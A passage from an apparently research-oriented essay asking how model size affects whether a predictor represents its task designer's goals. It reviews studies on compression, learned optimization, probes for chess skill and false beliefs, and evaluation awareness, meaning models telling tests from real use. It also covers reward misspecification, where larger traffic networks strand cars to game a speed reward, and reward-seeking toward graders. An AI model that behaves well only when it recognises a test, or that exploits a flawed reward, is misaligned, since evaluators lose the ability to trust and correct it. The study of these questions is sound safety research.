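At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the list would need about 11,000 parameters, the goal and its procedure about 2,800, and the summary about 830. A model with 5,000 parameters could therefore hold the goal but not the list, while one with 2,000 could hold only the summary. So even if we ignore that the summary is shorter than the goal, the argument implies at most that models in a middle range of sizes have room for the goal but not the list. It doesn't imply that the smallest models represent goals. The exact limits are unreliable, since a network may store a procedure less efficiently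 than the random strings used to measure the 3.6 bits.

The most doubtful number in the example is the 10,000 bits for the procedure. Deriving fork puzzles from the goal of teaching forks requires knowing what a fork is, which positions allow one and how hard it is to spot. A model that is good at solving puzzles has already learned much of this. If it has more than 71 percent of the procedure, the goal adds fewer than 3,000 bits and is shorter than the summary from the start, unless the same chess knowledge also shortens the summary.

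This gives the original hypothesis some unexpected support, because representing the goal takes little extra information once a model knows the domain. But a model that has just become competent might then need only a little more capacity to represent the goal, which would leave a developer little room to set a size limit that allows competence but keeps the model from representing the goal.

### A short description can contain the wrong goal

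Even when a goal gives a short description, it may not be the designer's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour π into a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They argue that the simplest pair usually isn't the true one, even when the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

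They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Some of the simplest pairs are degenerate. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just contains the behaviour. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues it as badly as possible. The coach who wants students to learn forks and picks puzzles well sets the same puzzles as a coach who wants them never to learn forks and picks puzzles as badly as possible for that purpose. The descriptions of the two coaches are about equally long.

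A model that only predicts puzzles doesn't need to distinguish these twins. It could predict well using a variable that varies with the coach's aims, without representing whether the coach wants forks learned or not. That variable might still count as an intention-level abstraction, but it would be a poor basis for inferring what the coach values.

The same argument limits how much a goal can shorten a description. A planner combined with a reward function is a program that produces the behaviour, so the two together can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Orseau and colleagues similarly point out that if devices can be arbitrary programs, some of them contain an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. A goal is therefore a shorter description only compared with particular alternatives, such as a list of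 puzzles or a table of reactions. Which alternatives matter for a neural network depends on what its architecture can represent and what training can find.

It can also be unclear how specific the goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a formal model fits a system, not objective facts about it. The coach might be teaching knight forks, tactics in general, or whatever keeps the club's members paying. Description length helps a little, because an extra detail is worth including only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. But several versions of the goal may give descriptions of about the same length, and an experimenter who finds an internal variable may not be able to say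 which version it tracks.

### Short programs and small networks

The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a related argument about models that pursue goals of their own. It considers when training would produce a model that internally searches for actions that score well on some objective. One reason it gives is that search can compress behaviour. The exact turns through a long maze take many bits to list, but a general method for solving mazes is short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even if the training data contain only one maze.

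Variety in the tasks pushes the same way. Suppose training can apply P bits of selection in total, and has to divide them among K situations that each call for different behaviour. If the model does its own search, that search contributes x bits in every situation, but building it uses up f(x) bits of the training. The total selection applied to each situation is

(P − f(x))/K + x

One more bit of search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than K bits of training to build. Search is more useful when the tasks are more varied. The paper presents this as a toy model, and the reasoning is similar to that for why a goal becomes worthwhile after 505 puzzles.

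However, a model that searches for good moves may represent nothing about the person who set the position. The paper comes closer to discussing task designers when it suggests that modelling humans could provide a very good prior for human-generated data. It presents this as a theoretical possibility and reports no experiments on it.

It is also unclear whether this pressure is stronger in small networks. *Notes on Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a reader's summary of the paper, lists two considerations that conflict for a small model. A bias towards simple functions makes learned search more likely, but so does greater capacity, because a larger model gives training more algorithms to choose from. Making a model smaller could therefore increase the pressure to compress while leaving the model unable to represent the compact algorithm.

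A short program doesn't necessarily fit in a small network, either. Programs are often short because they repeat a step many times. An ordinary feedforward network has to implement each repetition in separate layers, so a loop that takes one line of code might need a deep network. Search also uses a lot of computation, according to *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Under the post's argument, simplicity might still be the deciding factor in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. But chess and most other fields where developers would want a domain predictor have plenty of regularities. In such domains, a model might do better by using rules of thumb about the coach's habits than by working out what would serve the coach's purpose.

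### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Experiments have tested part of this argument, the choice between the list and the summary. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences generated from a fixed set of tasks and compared their predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor treats the training tasks as the only possible tasks, while the generalizing predictor has learned the distribution from which the experimenters drew them.

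In one of their settings, each task is an urn containing balls of several colours, and the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn from one urn. The memorizing predictor stores the contents of every training urn and predicts from the ones that fit the balls drawn so far. The generalizing predictor allows for any mixture of colours. If there are eight colours and four of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 28 percent. It can handle new urns, but it does worse than the memorizing predictor on the training urns.

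Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had earlier found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that the number of training tasks determines which predictor a transformer resembles. Each task had eight hidden weights that turned inputs into a noisy answer, and the model had to infer this relationship from up to 16 examples. A model trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks, but one trained on many behaved like the generalizing predictor, which here is ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting noisy data.

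They located the change by giving models more examples of the same tasks. Below a certain number of tasks, the extra examples made a model more like the memorizing predictor, and above it, more like the generalizing predictor, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss. This task-diversity threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a transformer with 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for one with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. The smaller model switched to generalizing with about an eighth as many tasks.

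Widening the embeddings raised the threshold for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Adding layers also raised it for the smaller model. Weight decay, which discourages large parameter values during training, lowered the threshold in the larger model, so developers can encourage generalization without shrinking a model. However, stronger weight decay also made performance worse.

The transformer had learned something closer to the general method, rather than trying to memorize the tasks and storing them too imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the memorizing predictor's knowledge of each task, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version.

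### Why wider models memorize more

Wurgaft and colleagues explained the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In their formula, N is the number of training steps, not a model's width, and D is the number of different tasks:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor, and ΔL(D) is how much lower its loss is on the training tasks. The last term, the difference in complexity, stands for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated these complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software and taking the smallest result. The constants α and γ set how fast evidence from training accumulates, and β sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity.

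The complexity of the memorizing predictor grows with the number of tasks, like the coach's list, while that of the generalizing predictor doesn't. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours generalizing. As training continues, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more and may eventually tip the balance. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which this happens:

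N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before the model switched to memorizing.

A model's predictions should then blend those of the two predictors, with the memorizing predictor's share given by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−η)). After fitting only α, β and γ, Wurgaft and colleagues could closely predict the transformers' outputs without looking at their parameters. Averaged across 72 combinations of setting, width, sequence length and task dimension, their predictions had an R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

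They also varied the width of the transformers' feedforward layers. Wider models memorized over a larger range of conditions, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width, so wide models behaved as if they were penalized less for complexity. Suppose the coach's list takes 40,000 bits and the summary takes 3,000. With β at 0.5, the difference K_M^β − K_G^β is 145. With β at 0.3, it is only 13, so the list overtakes the summary after much less training.

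This is the best experimental support for the idea that small models lean towards compact descriptions. However, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, and they dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only makes a model generalize more. A small model that generalizes after a short training run might therefore memorize after a long one. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed file size is a crude measure of how much of a transformer a predictor takes up.

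### From a distribution to a designer

None of these experiments had a task designer with a goal for the model to learn. The researchers drew the urns and the regression weights at random from a fixed distribution, and a model that learned this distribution had learned the equivalent of the coach's summary. The results therefore suggest that a small model would stop relying on the list sooner than a large one, but not that it would learn the goal instead of the summary, which was much shorter in the example.

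Memorizing also does not imply that a model has no goal variable. If each task is a single puzzle, a model that memorizes all of them does not need to represent the motif. But if each task is a lesson on one motif, such as forks or pins, a memorizing predictor stores the lessons it has seen and infers the current one from the puzzles so far, which requires a variable for the current motif. The model would fail on a motif the coach had never taught before, but for the thirty familiar motifs it could pass the probe and intervention tests for an intention-level abstraction. Large models could therefore memorize more and still represent what the coach is currently teaching.

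Testing whether small models represent a designer's goal rather than a summary of the tasks would require a designer who changes the tasks for reasons, and data that includes those reasons. A chess model trained only on positions and solutions has no access to the tournament results that lead the coach to switch to endgames. It can detect the switch afterwards but can't predict it, so representing the coach's deeper aim would save no bits. If developers added the students' wrong answers to the data, the model could start to predict which motif the coach would return to, and representing the goal would begin to justify the bits it uses. How much a small model gains from representing the designer's goal therefore depends partly on what developers leave out of the data.

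## Experiments on model size and representing people's skill and beliefs

The published experiments closest to the question test whether models represent other facts about people, such as how well a chess player plays, what a reviewer thinks of a product, or what a character in a story believes. Some use small models trained on a single domain, and others use general language models of many sizes.

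*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early statement of the idea behind these experiments. It proposes that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these inferences affect what they predict. Documents on the web often contradict each other, but each usually has a single author, so a model that has inferred what the author believes can better predict the rest of the document.

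Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe both. A small recurrent network learned to predict 10,000 short articles without being told who wrote them. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for one type of author, 89 percent of its output matched that type's beliefs.

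### What reviewers think of a product

One of Andreas's real examples is a domain predictor. In 2017, OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* described a network with 4,096 units that had learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was praising or criticizing the product. Its value predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, although the network had never seen a rating. Holding the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

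This result counts against the idea that a model masters its domain before it represents people. As Andreas points out, the reviews this network wrote still contained serious grammatical errors. The formula for feature utility can explain why the network learned to represent the reviewer's attitude anyway. A reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout a review, so knowing it reduces the error on many predictions, while some grammar rules matter only occasionally.

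However, the experiment used only one size of network, so we can't tell from it how small a network could be and still learn this. The unit may also track the tone of the words so far, which is easier to compute than what the reviewer wanted to tell other customers.

### Players' skill in small chess models

Chess is better for studying model size because players' ratings measure their skill independently of any model. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two transformers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. The text contained only the moves. One model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both were 512 units wide.

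Karvonen then trained linear probes on the activations to predict which piece, if any, stood on each square, and whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The rating probes used games that had reached turns 25 to 35. Karvonen also probed untrained networks as a control, since even random parameters pass on some information about the input.

| | 25 million parameters | 50 million parameters |
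|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares, untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Skill read correctly | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Skill, untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Win rate after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| The same, with skill raised | 31.3% | 43.2% |

So a model with 25 million parameters already tracks a trait of the people who produced its data, and doubling the number of layers raises the probes' accuracy by only about two percentage points. In both models, the probes predict skill less accurately than they predict the board, but no model could reach 100 percent on skill because a few dozen moves don't reveal a player's exact rating.

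To check whether the models use this information, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting the resulting vector while the models played cut the larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, and the smaller model's from 49.6 to 5.5 percent. Adding the vector helped only slightly in normal games, but much more in games that began with 20 random moves (last two rows of the table).

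Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like bad players' moves, so the models predict more bad moves. In support of this, a probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. But no weak player had made those moves. The variable the probe reads seems to track the quality of the moves so far, which is a good guide to skill only if a player chose them. Similarly, a variable that counts recent forks could be mistaken for a representation of a coach's goal.

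The prediction task also matters. Karvonen's models predicted moves that people had played, and weak players make different moves from strong ones. An estimate of a player's skill would not help a model predict the solutions to puzzles.

The experiment also can't show whether the models learned the domain or the players' skill first. Both models made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time and tracked skill, and Karvonen didn't train a smaller one. In this setup, skill therefore becomes detectable somewhere at or below 25 million parameters.

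### A chess model that receives the rating

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines how Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which chess move a person would play, uses information about a player's skill. Unlike Karvonen's models, Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 bands. It therefore doesn't have to infer skill, so the study is not evidence that domain predictors do.

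The researchers wanted to know whether Maia-2's activations contain less chess knowledge when it predicts a weak player's move. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which the model predicts a serious mistake for a weak player but the best move for a stronger one. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, including forks, pins and poorly defended pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly varied with the player's rating.

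They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Even when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating band, it reached 80 percent in the lowest. The activations for weak players therefore contained enough information to find the best move, but the original network used it differently.

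This suggests that a model can represent many kinds of player with one body of chess knowledge and a single variable that changes how that knowledge affects the choice of move. A coach's motif might work the same way and need little extra capacity, but Jiao and colleagues did not vary the size of the model, so they did not measure how much it would need.

Their result also makes competence harder to measure. If a model imitates people, its weak moves may reflect those players' skill rather than its own. An experimenter who judged it by its moves could overestimate how large a model must be to learn chess, and so wrongly conclude that models learn to represent people at a smaller size.

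### Stories about mistaken beliefs

The experiments with the widest range of sizes concern beliefs. Suppose David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back to serve it, he should look in the garage, because he doesn't know Marta moved it. Psychologists call this a false-belief task and have used versions of it with children since the 1980s. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine and should look in the fridge. A good test needs both versions, since a model that always chose the original location would get every false-belief story right.

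In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models from five families on 192 such passages. They varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used a verb such as "thinks" or an action such as "looks for", and which of the two locations the passage mentioned first. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the locations.

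In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on what the character had seen. The models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The best models reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions made a significant difference. But the best models, which were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, did better than the 32-billion-parameter versions.

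Comparing finished models from different families can't separate the effect of size from the models' other differences. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested models at many points during training. Size helped only if the model had enough training text. Models from the Pythia family, which had about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model had plenty of text but did not benefit from it. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training.

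### Scene facts before beliefs

Rivière and colleagues also asked about the facts of each scene, such as where the wine started, where it ended up and who moved it. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned these facts earlier than the characters' beliefs, and got them right more often. Grammar comes earlier still. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found that OLMo 2 needed about an eighth of its training text to do better than chance on false beliefs, at least 25 times as much as it needed for basic grammar.

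We would expect this order, with grammar and scene facts before beliefs, if models learn a domain before they represent people. But this is the order within one model's training, and it carries over to models of different sizes only if a larger model learns the same skills in the same order and gets further, as Michaud and colleagues assumed.

The 13-billion-parameter model got many questions about David's beliefs right without reliably representing the facts that should explain them. To work out where David will look, a reader has to know that he put the wine in the garage. But when Rivière and colleagues asked who had put the item in its first location, the model tended to name the wrong character, the equivalent of Marta. When they asked where Marta thinks the wine is, it favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. These errors make it doubtful that the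 model has a general ability to work out what people believe.

### How a single word distorts the results

The word "thinks" accounts for part of the improvement with size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on the same 192 passages and found that larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the end of their main training phase, before the later stages that produced the released models. The last two rows show how many percentage points more often the model chose the original location when the character had not seen the move than when it had, calculated by adding the accuracies for false and true beliefs and subtracting 100. A model whose answers did not depend on what the character saw would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

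| | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| False belief, action verb | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, action verb | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Effect of what the character saw, "thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |
| Effect of what the character saw, action verb | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |

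When the prompt uses "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chooses the original location nearly as often when the character saw the move as when the character did not, so its high accuracy on false-belief stories with that word comes mostly from a habit of choosing the original location. Without "thinks", what the character saw affects the choice much more, and this effect grows with model size. The smallest model hardly distinguishes the two kinds of story. Larger models therefore track beliefs better, but accuracy on false-belief stories alone exaggerates the improvement.

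Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from how people use "thinks". We tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and "Alex knows" when Alex is right. To test this, they calculated the average difference in activations between passages with "thinks" and the same passages with an action verb instead. Adding this difference to a 7-billion-parameter model's activations raised its accuracy on false-belief stories without "thinks" and lowered it on the matching true-belief stories. People have the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found that its size in people was near the middle of the range for models.

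### A boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) designed simpler tests that such shortcuts can't solve. In one, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna. The model must complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The order of events varies, so repeating the last colour doesn't work. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with about 7 billion succeeded, although only one model family included both a model that failed and one that succeeded.

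Much of this boundary depended on how the researchers asked the question. After four worked examples, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87 percent, whatever the order of events. The boundary held up better on another task, in which the model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then answers questions about both her belief and the cup's real color. With worked examples, larger models reached at least 95 percent, but the 3-billion-parameter model only learned a strategy that depended on sentence order.

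Prompting mattered even more for questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Models without further training to follow instructions failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters when asked the plain question. But when the prompt took them through the steps, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters got nearly every answer right. An experimenter who had used only the plain question would have concluded that even 32 billion parameters were too few.

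Steele and colleagues also examined the activations of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same small set of directions represents a colour whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes. Other directions, active at the end of the question, determine which of the two the model reports. Removing the directions that select the believed colour from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

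Keeping beliefs separate from reality thus uses only a small part of these models' width. If this is also true of smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter model probably has enough room to store a belief and fails for another reason. It may lack the computation needed to select the right belief, or training may not have taught it to do so. The number of dimensions a variable occupies could therefore be a poor guide to how large a model must be to learn it.

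### Probes also find more grammar in larger models

Studies with linear probes have also found better representations of beliefs in larger models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on two models with about 7 billion parameters and could separately decode what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader of the story would believe. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work on several model families found that such representations become more reliable with size and with training to follow instructions. Irrelevant changes in wording still altered the representation of a character's belief, but the representation of the true situation was fairly stable.

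But probes for things other than skill and beliefs also work better in larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used probes to look for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in 25 models. The probes found 13.4 percent of the contrasts in a model with 14 million parameters and 94 percent in one with 14 billion. So an improvement with size in probes for beliefs wouldn't by itself show that models learn about people last. An experimenter would have to compare probes for people with probes for the domain in the same models, as Karvonen did with skill and squares.

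### From skill and beliefs to goals

A chess model with 25 million parameters tracks its players' skill, while a language model forty times larger barely tracks what a character knows. A likely reason is that knowing a player's skill helps predict nearly every move in a chess game, but few sentences on the web depend on someone's mistaken belief. So the sizes at which general language models track beliefs may be a poor guide to the size at which a restricted model would represent the people behind its data.

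These experiments on skill and belief don't vary what a person wants. In the data for Karvonen's models, nearly all players are presumably trying to win. In the stories, David wants the wine whether or not he knows where it is. A model can therefore represent skill or belief while treating the goal as fixed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, skill and belief are part of the planner, which turns wants into actions, and not part of the reward. The coach's goal changes from week to week, and an intention-level abstraction has to track that change. The reviewers' attitudes are closer to goals, because some reviewers want to recommend a product and others want to warn people about it.

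The reviewers, players and characters also did not design the models' tasks. Karvonen designed the chess models' task and chose the 16 million games partly to test whether a larger dataset would give better results than earlier work on the board game Othello. That purpose was the same for every game, so representing it would not have helped the models predict moves.

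## Experiments on model size and recognizing tests and graders

The people who write a test and the program that scores a model's answers in training both set the model a task. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use, or work out what a grader rewards, therefore comes closer to representing a task designer than a model that tracks a chess player's skill. Researchers have studied both abilities, mostly in general language models, because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only while someone is checking.

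### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Two studies measured it across many model sizes with nearly the same probe and got conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rises with size according to a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law.

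Both studies built their probes from the same 203 artificial pairs of prompts, in which one version fits a test and the other fits ordinary use. At each layer, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each half, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v. They then scored 400 other prompts from a public collection, the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them from tests and half from ordinary use:

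s = (1/T) Σ h_t · v

Here h_t is the activation at the t-th token of the prompt and T is the number of tokens.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores separate the two kinds of prompt. It is the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. If two test prompts score 3 and 1, and two ordinary prompts score 2 and 0, the test prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, with the order reversed, so Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the distance from 0.5.

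Both studies report the best layer for each model. This slightly favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances to score well by luck.

### The power law and the models it leaves out

Under a power law, awareness is proportional to model size raised to some fixed power. Chaudhary and colleagues based their power law on models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They drew a smoothed trend line through the results but gave no exponent. Such a law must fail at some size, because an AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

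Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but list only ten outside the Qwen family, which they left out of the main analysis. Those ten are five versions of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and they describe its largest version as an outlier because its probe results varied unusually across layers. The trend therefore depends heavily on comparisons between families, which differ in much more than size. Formatting also affected the results, since the default prompt template gave a substantially higher AUROC on GPT-OSS than the other two they tried.

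The paper excluded the Qwen 2.5 models because their results looked anomalous, and it linked the anomaly to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. Its appendix shows that awareness of being tested did not rise with size in Qwen. Excluding a family because its results look wrong makes a scaling law easier to find, so the exclusion needs independent evidence of contamination.

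Manek noted that the earlier evidence concerned mathematics benchmarks, and tested whether the models had memorized the benchmark that both studies used. Manek first gave each model the first 60 percent of a question and had it generate the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the real ending averaged between 0.11 and 0.16 for every model, with no clear difference between Qwen and the others. Memorized questions should also be easier to predict, but every model predicted the benchmark questions less well than similar questions from the same dataset. These results suggest that the models had not memorized this benchmark, but their training data may still have included a great deal about AI tests in general.

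### More sizes within each family

Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek probed each model and also asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Position of best layer (0% = first, 100% = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
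| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

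In Qwen 2.5 the AUROC rises, falls and then partly recovers as size increases, and in Gemma 2 it falls with every increase in size. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.025, so Gemma's fall of 0.17 is much too large to be chance. Qwen's drop of 0.10 between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably real, but the recovery after that may be noise.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and neither found a steady rise with model size in that family. Manek's results rule out a law that holds within every family, but a looser trend across families could still exist.

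Neither design isolates the effect of size, because developers may also change the data or the training method between models of the same family. To find an onset size, researchers would need models that differ only in size, as in the experiments with planted tasks. In Manek's study, the probe already does better than chance on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, so these results don't identify a size below which the information is missing.

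### What the probes may be detecting

Models with a high AUROC could not always answer the question. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best probe result in its family but answered slightly worse than chance. The smallest Llama model had the highest AUROC of all but answered at chance, and it gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the prompts. The smallest Gemma model gave the best answers.

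Part of this gap comes from the measures themselves. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the researcher picks the layer where it is highest. A model that replies "deployment" to every prompt gets 50 percent, whatever its activations contain. Manek also used only one wording of the question, and the false-belief experiments showed how much wording can matter.

The position of the best layer raises a more basic doubt about whether the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer is late in smaller models and earlier in larger ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But the best layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model appears to be the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations as they entered each layer. At that point, each activation is the vector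 for a single token, which the network has not yet combined with any other. An average of those vectors reflects only which tokens the prompt contains, so the probe's best result on this model seems to require only vocabulary. A control based on word counts could show how much the results on the other models also depend on vocabulary.

If test prompts use different words from other prompts, a model can recognize them without representing anyone who wrote them. A chess model trained on puzzles and ordinary games might likewise recognize a puzzle because one side suddenly has a winning tactic. That would help it predict the next move, since players in ordinary games often miss such tactics. But recognizing a puzzle is different from representing what the coach wants to teach. Neither study included an intervention, so neither shows that the models use this information.

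### Larger networks and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied network size within narrow domains. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, to train networks to control simulated traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, give insulin to a patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. In nine cases, they rewarded the network for a proxy that differed from what they wanted, then measured how well it did on both.

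They changed the networks' width and depth, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, more capable networks did worse by the true measure, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one case, the true aim was to keep journeys short, but the networks were rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars already on the highway moving quickly but left the cars on the ramp stuck there.

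A larger network could also serve the designers better. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points in the real game as well. Even with the network size fixed, longer training on another Riverraid proxy eventually lowered the true reward, as did finer control over the cars' acceleration in the traffic simulation.

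The traffic network's inputs were the positions and speeds of the cars it controlled and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. They included nothing about the engineers or their wish for short journeys. The larger networks exploited the engineers' mistake because they were better at raising the reward, which didn't require them to represent it as a mistake.

Researchers now distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking more carefully. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines the first as unintended behaviour that earns a high reward, and the second as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles was reward-hacking, although it had no concept of a reward model. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat on a coding task because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though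 it does what its developers wanted.

Pan and colleagues' results therefore don't show that larger networks represent their designers. They do give a separate reason a small domain model might be safer, which is that it may not be capable enough to exploit a badly chosen reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) directly tests whether models act on beliefs about a grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is close to an intention-level abstraction, except that the grader is a program, and what it rewards may differ from what its developers want.

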